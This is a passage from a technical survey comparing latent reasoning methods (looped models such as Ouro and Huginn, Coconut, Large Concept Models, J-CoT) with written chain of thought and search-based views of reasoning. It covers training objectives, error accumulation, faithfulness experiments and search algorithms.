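$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\ell_t \;-\; \beta\, H(p)$$

The last term rewards the gate for spreading its probabilities over several loops. Without it, the gate tends to put nearly all the probability on the final loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so the gate shifts probability towards them, which gives them more training and improves them further.

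In a second phase, Zhu and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to judge whether another loop pays off. They measure the improvement $I$ that a loop brought over the one before and turn it into a target probability of continuing:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(I - \gamma)}}, \qquad k = 50, \quad \gamma = 0.005$$

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. A loop that brings no improvement gives 0.44, the lowest possible target, because $I$ can't fall below zero. With these constants, the gate learns to continue when loops help but gets little signal either way when they don't.

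Later work suggests that the gate adapts less than Zhu and colleagues intended. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, recorded where Ouro's tokens stopped across a range of benchmarks. Nearly all stopped at the second or third loop, depending on the threshold, and practically none at the first. Most stopped at the same loop as the token before them. Mishra and colleagues trace this to the reward for spreading, which applies to every token separately and so pushes the gate towards similar probabilities for all of them. They apply it to the average over a whole batch instead:

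$$\text{KL}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, \text{uniform}), \qquad \bar{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i$$

where $\pi_i$ is the list of stopping probabilities for token $i$. Easy tokens can then stop early with confidence and hard ones late, as long as the batch as a whole uses all the loops. In small models that Mishra and colleagues trained from scratch, tokens did stop at more varied depths.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a small test in which the gate chose the number of loops for each question. On 50 held-out questions, this gave no robust gain over assigning the same loop counts at random. The test is weak evidence against the gate's original use, because it averaged the gate's output over each prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues designed the gate to work token by token.

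Stopping early also saved no computation in Ouro as released. When a model attends to an earlier token, it reads vectors stored when that token was processed, and Ouro stores a separate set for each loop. If one token stopped after the second loop and a later one went on to the third, the later token would need third-loop vectors that don't exist, so the program computes every loop for every token. Storing a set per loop also makes memory use grow with the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes. Mishra and colleagues let the later token read the set from the earlier token's last completed loop, as Geiping and colleagues had already done in Huginn. This cut Ouro's computation by up to 30 per cent without retraining or loss of performance.

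### Large Concept Models: predicting whole sentences

Huginn and Ouro still predict one token at a time. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts a larger unit, called a concept, which in practice is a sentence. An existing encoder called SONAR, trained largely on translation, turns each sentence into a single vector. The Large Concept Model reads the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next, which SONAR's matching decoder can turn into text in any of 200 languages. The encoder and decoder stay frozen while the model trains.

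The simplest version learns by reducing the squared distance between its prediction and the real next sentence:

$$\hat{x}_n = f(x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\hat{x}_n - x_n\|^2$$

Most texts could continue in many ways. If "She opened the letter" leads equally often to good news and to bad news, the prediction with the lowest squared error lies halfway between the two and may decode to neither. An ordinary language model avoids this problem because it assigns separate probabilities to different tokens.

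Barrault and colleagues therefore also tried diffusion, the method behind many image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, guided here by the preceding sentences, so different noise leads to different sentences. Another variant replaces the continuous vectors with codes from a finite set.

Several later projects keep the idea but change the training. *SONAR-LLM* sends the predicted vector through the frozen decoder and scores the words that come out, so it doesn't need diffusion. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) drops SONAR, learns a vocabulary of concepts together with the language model, and uses the predicted concept to guide ordinary token prediction. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) builds on that design.

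In the design by Barrault and colleagues, the model predicts sentence vectors, and a decoder turns each one into a sentence of the output. They describe this prediction as reasoning at an abstract level, independent of any language. The model has no separate phase of thinking before it answers, so it departs less from writing than Coconut does. It composes its text sentence by sentence, and a person can read all of it.

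### J-CoT: passing on a weighted list of words

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, published in July 2026, look for a middle way between passing on words and passing on a whole hidden state. They build on J-space, a system of directions inside the model, one for each vocabulary item at each layer. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "four" at layer 12, for instance, tends to raise the score of "four" at the output. To find the directions, Wu and colleagues estimate a matrix $J_\ell$ that records how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final hidden state on average, and combine it with the output matrix $W_U$:

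$$D_\ell = J_\ell^\top W_U^\top$$

Each column of $D_\ell$, rescaled to length one, is the direction for one vocabulary item. The direction for "four" differs between layers 12 and 28 but is in the same column position at both, so weights extracted at layer 28 can be used to rebuild a vector from the directions at layer 12.

To extract the weights $a$ from a hidden state $h$, the program looks for a mixture of directions that comes close to $h$ and uses few of them:

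$$\Phi_\ell(h) = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - D_\ell a\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|a\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|a\|^2$$

The first term measures how well the mixture fits, and the second pushes most weights to zero. The third keeps the solution stable when several directions nearly coincide.

In the main experiments, on a model with 36 layers, the program adds eight blank positions, called carriers, after the question. One cycle then has three steps:

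1. At layer 12, the program rebuilds a vector for each carrier from the previous cycle's weights and adds it to the carrier's starting state, which already reflects the question.
2. Layers 13 to 28 process the carriers as they would any other positions. The carriers can attend to the question and to one another.
3. At layer 28, the program extracts new weights from each carrier. These eight lists of weights, which Wu and colleagues call a *J-thought*, are all that goes on to the next cycle.

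In symbols, with $A_t$ for the weights after cycle $t$, $B$ for the carriers' starting states, $G$ for a gate between 0 and 1, and $F$ for layers 13 to 28:

$$A_t = \Phi_{28}\Big(F\big(B + G \odot D_{12} A_{t-1}\big)\Big), \qquad A_0 = 0$$

The cycles end when the weights change by less than 2 per cent, on a normalised scale, for two cycles in a row. Otherwise, they end after eight cycles by default. The model then writes its answer while attending to the final state of the carriers.

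The J-CoT-Zero version keeps the gate fully open and the procedure needs no training, although Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the underlying model on worked solutions. J-CoT-Train learns the gate and the carriers' starting embeddings over 10,000 steps while the model stays frozen.

Each weight corresponds to a vocabulary item, so a person can print the words with the largest weights after every cycle. Wu and colleagues warn against reading this list as a written rationale. Each word labels a direction that tends to promote that word at the output, and the method would work just as well if the direction also stood for something else. The weights also cover only what passes between cycles, while the model computes with its full hidden states between layers 12 and 28.

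### Why unwritten steps are hard to train

In ordinary language-model training, the text supplies the correct token at every position, so every prediction has a target. Because the whole text is known in advance, the model can also process all its positions in parallel, so training on a written solution of a thousand tokens takes one forward pass.

Continuous thoughts have no known correct values to train on, so the training target has to come from elsewhere. Coconut (Hao et al.) uses the text that follows the thoughts, and CODI also uses the hidden state that a written chain produces just before the answer. Huginn is trained to predict the right next token at the end of its looping, and Ouro after each loop, so their targets constrain the outcome of a step but not the step itself. Continuous thoughts also can't be processed in parallel during training, because each one is the input to the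 next. Coconut therefore needs $n + 1$ sequential forward passes to train on an example with $n$ thoughts.

The corrections then have to travel back along the same route. To learn how the first thought $h_1$ should change, the training program follows its effect on the second, the second's effect on the third, and so on to the loss:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_n} \cdot \frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_{n-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}$$

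Long products like this are unstable. If every factor halves the signal, less than one four-billionth of it is left after 32 steps. If every factor increases the signal by half, it grows more than 400,000-fold. In real models, attention and the running sum of the residual stream reduce this instability by giving the signal shorter routes, but they don't remove it. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops and cut the number to four after sudden jumps in the loss, which they attribute to gradients compounding from loop to loop. Geiping and colleagues limited the problem by following gradients through only eight loops.

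Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts, needs no target for the individual steps, but it does need attempts that differ. A model that writes its reasoning can produce a hundred different chains for one problem, and training can make the tokens of the successful ones more probable. Coconut and CODI produce the same thoughts every time they get the same question, and the vectors they feed back have no probabilities for training to raise.

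Ouro can sample its written tokens, but the fast software for generating attempts assumes that every token passes through the same number of layers. Zhu and colleagues first generated text with all four loops and computed the losses as if the tokens had stopped earlier, which didn't help. When they instead fixed the number of loops at four throughout, training ran normally but brought no improvement, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning.

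### The methods compared

The sampling column refers to the intermediate steps. All the models except the Large Concept Model can still sample the tokens of their final answer.

| Method | What it carries forward at each step | Training it needs | Can the steps be sampled at random? | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | One token | Next-token prediction, often on worked solutions | Yes | Every step |
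| Coconut | The final hidden state | Written solutions, replaced by thoughts stage by stage | No | Only the tokens that the output layer would assign to a thought |
| CODI | The final hidden state, after a small added network | Written solutions, plus matching of one hidden state before the answer | No | As for Coconut |
| Soft Thinking | A probability-weighted average of token embeddings | None | No | The most probable tokens at each step |
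| Huginn | The core's state, with the encoded input supplied again on each loop | Next-token prediction from scratch, with random numbers of loops | Only the starting noise, which training teaches the model to disregard | The next-token prediction after any loop |
| Ouro | The hidden states from the top of the stack | Next-token prediction from scratch, scored after every loop, then separate training of the gate | No | The next-token prediction after each loop |
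| Large Concept Model | A sentence embedding | Next-sentence prediction between a frozen encoder and decoder | Yes with diffusion, no in the simplest version | Every sentence, once decoded |
| J-CoT | Weights on vocabulary items, for eight carriers | None for J-CoT-Zero beyond fine-tuning of the model; a gate and carrier embeddings for J-CoT-Train | No | A weighted list of words for each carrier |

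## The view that the written steps are the reasoning

Supporters of the written-steps view can point out that language models became much better at multi-step problems when they began writing out the steps, and that leading models still write them out.

### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

In 2021, large language models could write simple programs but struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to the models having to answer in one forward pass. They trained models to write intermediate results in a *scratchpad* before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 plus the carry gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

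Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten. All the models failed completely on these longer sums without a scratchpad, while larger models did better than smaller ones when they had one. But scratchpads didn't always help. After training on only 374 programming tasks, a model that traced each program line by line got 5 per cent of the outputs right, while one that predicted the output directly got 10 per cent.

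Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a large enough model needed no extra training to write out its steps. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and the model wrote its own solution in the same style. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained nothing. On one-step problems, even the large models gained little or did worse.

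Wei and colleagues also tested why writing the steps helped, using a model with 137 billion parameters. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it did about as well as with no steps, which suggests that extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either, so the steps weren't just a reminder of relevant knowledge. The test with dots is the weaker of the two, because nobody had trained the model to compute with dots.

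### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Prompting makes a model imitate the way people write out solutions, which may not suit the model, while reinforcement learning lets it find its own way. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the company saw the first convincing results in mid-2023 in a project called RLSlow. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) then introduced o1, a model trained this way. It averaged 74 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

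The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned from questions and answers without any worked solutions. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The training program takes 32 questions and samples 16 attempts at each from the model.
2. The program scores the attempts by fixed rules. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one and runs computer code on test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model earns a separate reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
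3. The program compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the other attempts at the same question, which gives its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

4. The program changes the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

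For the last step, the program compares the probability of an attempt $o_i$ under the new weights with its probability under the old ones, and maximises the average over all attempts of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question. The clipping removes any benefit from raising a successful attempt's probability by more than a set factor at once. The last term penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy, which the program updates every 400 steps.

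R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during 10,400 training steps. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek did not reward either behaviour. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training, response length and accuracy both jumped.

Apart from the format, this training rewards only the answer, so it favours whatever writing tends to lead to correct answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it shapes the written steps much as it shapes hidden states, only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. This gives good reason to expect the model to use what it writes. But the same updates also change how the model computes its hidden states, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show how much the text contributed.

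The training also doesn't favour text that people find easy to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek rewarded the later R1 model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is now the standard way to train reasoning models. Raschka notes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still learns this way and still writes out its intermediate reasoning. According to press reports, the model also loops its layers. Raschka thinks this is likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

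### Carrying results beyond one forward pass

An ordinary transformer can perform only a limited number of serial steps in one forward pass, and it can exceed that limit only by writing text. Korbak and colleagues therefore conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps must at some point pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, which is enough for many problems. In long addition, for example, each column needs only a carry of 0 or 1 from the column before. Written steps therefore work better for problems whose intermediate results are short, such as a digit, a name or an equation.

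The argument shows that hard enough problems force some of the working into the text, but a reader might not recognise it, because a model could give words private meanings, as Korbak and colleagues concede. They think current models mostly don't, because training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. The argument also depends on the architecture. Huginn's loops and Coconut's continuous thoughts provide other routes for intermediate results, so the argument doesn't show that reasoning in general has to be written.

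### Committing to a discrete state

Nye and colleagues suggested that writing out the steps also makes small errors less likely to build up, because "states are quantized to token embeddings". Suppose the model gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.9 where a flawless calculation would have given 0.99. Once it writes "6", the next pass receives the same embedding in both cases, whereas a continuous thought would pass the discrepancy on.

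Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, work this out mathematically. If the most probable token has probability $I$, its score before the softmax exceeds the runner-up's by at least

$$\log \frac{I}{1-I}$$

With $I = 0.99$ the lead is at least 4.6, so a small disturbance won't change which token comes first. With $I = 0.6$ the lead could be as small as 0.4. A model that feeds its hidden state back has no such protection. Suppose each of $M$ steps adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the vector's $d$ entries and multiplies the existing error by $L$. The expected squared error at the end is then

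$$\frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\; d\,\sigma^2$$

After six steps with $L = 1.5$, this is about 103 times the error from a single step. With $L = 0.5$, it is only 1.33 times the single-step error and barely grows after that, so errors build up seriously only if the steps don't shrink earlier ones.

Zou and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by adding random noise while it solved GSM8K problems. The accuracy of the version that wrote its steps stayed level until the noise reached a threshold, then fell sharply. The Coconut version's accuracy began to fall at the smallest amount of noise. The test favours writing because Zou and colleagues added noise to the writing version just before it chose each token, and choosing a token can remove the noise. Noise added in earlier layers would stay in the hidden states that later positions use through attention.

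Without added noise, GPT-2 solved 42.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems with written steps and 34.1 per cent with Coconut. This fits the argument, but the written solutions also took about 25 tokens against Coconut's 8, so some of the gap may come from extra computation. On ProsQA, a set of logic problems that require finding a route through a graph, written steps did much worse, solving 77.5 per cent against Coconut's 97.0. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the model committing too early. Once it writes down a wrong branch, it has discarded the alternatives, and rounding to the nearest word can't correct that choice.

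A mixed design may get some of both benefits. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes VITAL, a method that writes out some steps and leaves the rest latent. Numbers make up a much larger share of its written text than of a full chain of thought, as expected if exact values gain most from being discrete. VITAL was also more robust to added noise than Coconut.

This argument supports discrete symbols over continuous vectors, and it supports natural language only because words are one kind of discrete symbol. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes reasoning in discrete codes that aren't words, and lists less error accumulation as one of their advantages.

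### Steps that people and programs can check

Written steps let people see where a solution went wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer and found that 48 were sound, while the other two had reached the answer by chance. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46 per cent were almost right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. A reader can fix such an error without starting again. Models can also correct their own mistakes, and OpenAI reports that o1 learned to do so in training.

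Programs can take over some of the steps. A calculator can evaluate an expression the model has written. HOL Light, the program Lee and colleagues used for their rewrites, can check every step of a proof written in its formal language and reject the proof if one fails. A continuous thought would have to be translated into symbols before a program could do either. Writing the steps down doesn't check them, however, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad does nothing by itself to stop a model from moving from a correct step to an incorrect one.

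Written steps are useful because they can be checked, but that is poor evidence about where the reasoning happened. A model could find a proof in its hidden states and write it down afterwards, and a checker would still accept it. The evidence is better when a program computes the answer from the text, because an error in the text then changes the answer regardless of what the hidden states contained. Wang considers such systems the strongest case for the written-steps view. In Wang's multi-document task, where the written plan controlled retrieval, corrupting the text while keeping the relevant hidden state did 1.9 percentage points more damage than corrupting the hidden state while keeping the text. But the designers of such systems build in this dependence on the text, as Guu and colleagues did with their vectors, so it is weak evidence about a model that reasons in free text.

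### Text the answer depends on and text that accompanies it

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may be unable to solve a hard task otherwise, and it may tend to write out steps on easier tasks even when it could answer directly. The view that the written steps are the reasoning is plausible for the hard tasks but much less so for the easier ones.

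*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives an example of each from one model, Gemma 2 9B. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, changed a number or an operation in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K, only 3.9 per cent of the planted errors led to a wrong answer, so the written steps there mostly accompanied the solution rather than producing it. On harder arithmetic problems with many operations, changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

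A model that follows a planted error doesn't necessarily need the written steps. It might have solved some of the harder problems without any text, and on GSM8K it might need the steps but be good at recovering from a bad one. Nye and colleagues' addition experiments show the need more directly, since their models couldn't do the longer sums at all without a scratchpad. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that even when changing the text changes the answer, the model may also be relying on computation it never wrote down.

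Whether a task requires written steps also depends on the model. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require them as models learn to do more in their hidden states. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models have become better at solving problems without writing out steps.

### The objection that hidden states produce the text

Written steps can be part of the reasoning even though the model computes every word from its hidden states, just as paper plays a part in long division even though a person's brain produces every digit.

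Suppose someone divides 58,213 by 7. Seven goes into 58 eight times with a remainder of 2. The person writes down the 2, brings down the next digit to make 22, and continues until they reach 8,316 with a remainder of 1. If somebody secretly changes the first remainder to a 3, the person will continue from 32 and get 8,459. The person does each small division mentally but reads the previous remainder from the paper. In the same way, hidden states could work out every step of a solution while the text carried the results between steps. Wang's version of the written-steps hypothesis grants that the model needs hidden states to produce the text, so the objection doesn't refute it.

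The analogy doesn't prove the hypothesis either. Someone dividing 84 by 7 may already know that the answer is 12 while writing out the working, so changing a digit on the paper wouldn't change their answer. Even in the longer division, a person who remembered the remainder would notice the change and carry on from 22. A language model may also be able to carry on from the correct remainder if its hidden states at earlier positions already contain it.

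## The view that reasoning is search or extra computation in any medium

On a third view, how well a language model reasons depends on how many possibilities it explores and how well it checks them, whether it does this in words or in vectors. Similarly, a person who isn't sure of a long division can do it three times and compare the answers, either on paper or in their head. A more extreme version of this view, which Wang calls generic serial compute, leaves out the exploring and checking and attributes most of the gain to computing for longer. The two versions need separate evidence because a search uses computation specifically to compare alternatives.

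### Voting, trees and backtracking

The simplest method is *self-consistency*, or majority voting. The model writes several chains of thought for one question, sampling its tokens at random so that the chains differ, and the program takes the most common final answer. Suppose a model choosing between F and G is right 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. A vote among five chains is then right 68 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote lowers its accuracy to 32 per cent.

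A program can do better than a vote if it has a way to recognise good solutions. *Best-of-N* has a scorer rate $N$ solutions and keeps the one with the highest rating, so a correct answer can win even if it turns up only once. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts is correct, called *coverage*, is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With $p = 0.3$, five attempts have a coverage of 83 per cent. Real attempts by one model tend to share mistakes, so coverage grows more slowly than this. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) notes that the gains from extra attempts level off whichever way the program selects the answer.

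Voting and best-of-N compare finished solutions, whereas *Tree of Thoughts* compares partial ones. The program prompts the model to suggest several possible next steps, then to rate how promising each partial solution is. The program extends the best ones and drops the others, or returns to an earlier point if all of them are rated hopeless.

*Monte Carlo tree search* uses the results so far to decide where to look next. It often relies on a learned scorer, a network trained to estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed. In each round, the program starts at the beginning of the problem and moves along the branch with the highest value of

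$$\bar{v}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the average score found along branch $i$, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to all the branches at that point. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the program favours neglected branches. When the program comes to a step it hasn't tried, it scores the step and includes the score in the averages of all the branches that led there.

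On the graph problem, with $c = 1$ and a scorer that wrongly prefers B to C, the search could go like this:

1. The first two rounds try A–B and A–C, which the scorer rates 0.6 and 0.5.
2. In the third round, the program has visited both branches once, so it follows the higher average to B and tries D. No link leaves D, so D scores 0, and B's average falls to 0.3.
3. In the fourth round, B is worth 0.3 + 0.74 = 1.04 and C is worth 0.5 + 1.05 = 1.55. The program goes to C and tries E, which the scorer rates 0.7. C's average rises to 0.6.
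4. In the fifth round, C is worth 1.43 and B 1.13. The program follows C to E, tries the link to G, and has its answer.

The scorer was wrong about the first step, but the search recovered after one dead end. The procedure would work just as well if the program stored A–C–E as a sentence or as a vector, as long as the scorer could read it.

A model can also search without an external program, inside one long chain of thought. It might write "A links to B, and B links to D. D is a dead end, so go back to A. A also links to C." The model itself has to judge when to give up on a branch, as R1-Zero learned to do in training. *AlphaOne* (2025) distinguishes this *sequential scaling*, which changes how long the model thinks in one chain, from *parallel scaling*, which runs several attempts side by side. A model that backtracks can read its failed attempts and avoid repeating them, while separate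 attempts may all make the same mistake. But it has to explore branches one at a time, and a mistaken conclusion stays in the text, where it can mislead later steps.

### A random walk with easy and hard steps

In *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically how much search could help. They treat a chain of thought as a random walk among statements, which form $K$ clusters of about $M$ statements each. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, stay within a cluster. Hard steps, such as applying a theorem, lead to another cluster, and each has a probability proportional to a small number $\varepsilon$. Solving a problem means getting from a given first statement to a given last one, which takes a number of hard steps proportional to $K$.

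At any moment, the walk has roughly one chance in $M$ of being at a statement from which a hard step leads out of the cluster, and it then takes that step with a probability of about $\varepsilon$. This has to happen about $K$ times, so the expected length of the chain is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{KM}{\varepsilon}$$

Making the hard steps ten times as probable cuts the chain to a tenth of its length. Raising the probability of every unlikely step would not do this, because many unlikely steps stay within a cluster.

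Kim and colleagues therefore designed a search that finds the hard steps. It starts several walks from one statement, lets them wander until they have covered the cluster, and then records the step by which each walk leaves. Repeated from enough starting points, this almost certainly yields a complete list of the hard steps when $K$ is large. The whole search takes about as long as solving one problem without it. Kim and colleagues then prove what a model can gain from the list:

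| Use of the list | What changes | Expected length of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $KM/\varepsilon$ |
| Search with a guide | The program makes listed steps more probable as the model writes | $KM/\varepsilon_{\max}$ |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for listed steps change the model's own probabilities | About $KM/\varepsilon_{\max}$ |
| Distillation | A smaller model learns only the moves between clusters | Proportional to $K$ |

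Here $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\varepsilon$ the theorems allow, a little below $1/M$. Reinforcement learning barely alters the model's other probabilities, so the model should keep its existing abilities. The distilled model skips the easy steps, so its chains don't depend on $\varepsilon$. The original model can fill in those steps afterwards.

Kim and colleagues also prove that searching only nearby is sometimes useless. In their second task, the answer depends on which hard steps the path contains, where each hard step might, for example, switch a value between true and false. No reasonable amount of gradient-based training lets a learner that sees only the path and its immediate surroundings do appreciably better than guessing. Up close, a hard step between clusters looks the same as an unlikely step within one, so a learner must explore whole clusters to tell them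 apart.

These proofs need only a finite set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, so they would apply equally to states that aren't sentences. That fits the view that the medium doesn't matter. But Kim and colleagues assume that each step depends only on the current statement and that every available step is valid. In a real model, a step is often improbable because it is wrong, so a search that rewarded rare steps would find mistakes as well as insights unless something checked them.

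### Signs of search in hidden states

Researchers can look for search in the looped model Huginn while it isn't writing, because its output layers can decode a prediction from the hidden state after any loop. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tracked these predictions through 30 loops.

They wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options and presented each with its options in 25 random orders. Every question had one version with plausible wrong options, one with obviously unrelated wrong options, and one with no correct option. One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. Huginn first gave the options roughly equal probabilities, then gave "fish" the highest probability, and finally switched to "echinoderm".

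Cui and Ye count a run as backtracking if one option leads for at least three loops in a row, a different option later does the same, and that second option is the final answer. By this definition, the model backtracked in 32 per cent of runs with plausible options. In 72 per cent of those cases, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

Runs with backtracking were 34 per cent more accurate than runs without it, probably in relative terms. Backtracking runs ended on the correct option 52 per cent of the time, so a relative difference puts the other runs at about 39 per cent. A gap of 34 percentage points would put them at 18 per cent, which is worse than guessing among four options.

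The model also used more loops on harder questions. Its probabilities took 54 per cent more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated. Using unrelated options therefore reduced the number of loops by about 35 per cent, although Cui and Ye's abstract gives the reduction as 54 per cent. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 loops.

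Cui and Ye conclude that the model explores candidates, detects its errors and recovers from them. A simpler process could produce the same curves. Each loop might add a little evidence for every option, with evidence from word similarity arriving early and evidence from factual knowledge building up slowly. "Fish" would then lead at first and "echinoderm" would overtake it, without the model testing "fish" and rejecting it. The prompt also supplied all the candidates, so the model did not have to generate any.

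The accuracy difference doesn't show which of these readings is correct. Cui and Ye did not test whether altering hidden states to prevent backtracking lowers accuracy. The runs without backtracking include those in which the model got stuck on a tempting wrong option, which lower that group's average accuracy whatever the mechanism. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined the internals of the same model as it did arithmetic and found little evidence of structured steps. Intermediate results did not clearly come before final answers over successive loops.

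Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, did alter hidden states, in small models trained for a task much like the graph problem. Each question lists one-way links, and the model must identify which of two points can be reached from a starting point. They trained several four-layer models from scratch on routes of three to six links and tested them on routes of seven to twelve. One model fed its final hidden state back in, as Coconut does, to produce six continuous thoughts. They trained it without worked solutions, and it had to answer from those six vectors without access to the question.

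For each graph, Cheng and Zhang made a near-copy that swapped the destinations of two links, making the other candidate reachable instead. They ran the model on both graphs, copied one thought from the second run into the first, and let the model continue. If the model searches forward from the start, a swap early in the route should affect early thoughts, while a later swap should affect only later ones. The answers changed in this pattern. Each thought seemed to cover more than one link, which would explain how six thoughts could handle routes of up to twelve links.

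This is much better evidence of latent search than the curves from Huginn, because changing a thought changed the answer in the way we would expect if the model were searching. But the model was tiny, and its design forced all the information through the thoughts. The pattern was less clear in a second model that could still read the question while answering, as Coconut can. These swaps don't test Hao and colleagues' idea that a single thought might hold several branches in superposition.

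A model that wrote out its route did worst on the longer problems. It had learned to choose its first step partly by counting the links into and out of each neighbouring point, a shortcut that worked on its training problems. Writing out the steps of a search therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to search.

### Steering and sampling latent paths

Other researchers add the search from outside. Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2026), in *The Geometric Reasoner*, leave the model unchanged and let it write its reasoning in chunks of up to 512 tokens. Between chunks, a program looks for a good direction in latent space:

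1. It takes the final hidden state at the end of the last chunk and turns it into a vector of length one, called an *anchor*.
2. It makes eight new anchors by moving the old one a short way in random directions.
3. It tries out each new anchor by adding a small vector derived from it to the hidden states at every layer, while the model writes 32 more tokens (64 for programming tasks).
4. It scores the eight trials and uses the best anchor to steer the whole next chunk.

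The score of an anchor $a$, when the previous one was $z$, is

$$\text{Score}(a) = V - \lambda_b B - \lambda_u \max(0,\; a \cdot z - 0.2)$$

$V$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the trial, so it favours text to which the model assigns high probability. $B$ measures how abruptly the hidden states change direction from token to token. The last term encourages exploration by penalising an anchor that is too similar to the previous one. The weights $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_u$ set the balance between these terms.

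Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 18.7 to 27.8 per cent, and the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 28.4 to 40.1 per cent. Across two sets of mathematics problems, removing $V$ hurt performance more than removing any other single part of the score. It lowered the success rate, averaged over different numbers of attempts, from 53.2 to 43.7, while removing the similarity penalty lowered it to 49.1.

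Some of the gain comes from extra computation. Zhuang and colleagues put the overhead at 1.1 to 1.3 times, but their results also show the average number of tokens per mathematics problem rising from 2,600 to 7,000. Extra computation can't explain all of the gain, because the same kind of search over text used slightly more tokens, 7,500, and scored lower. It averaged 31.1 on the AIME, against 34.8 for the latent version and 24.0 for the unaided model, so search helped in both media. The reasoning was still written text, and latent space was used only to choose its direction.

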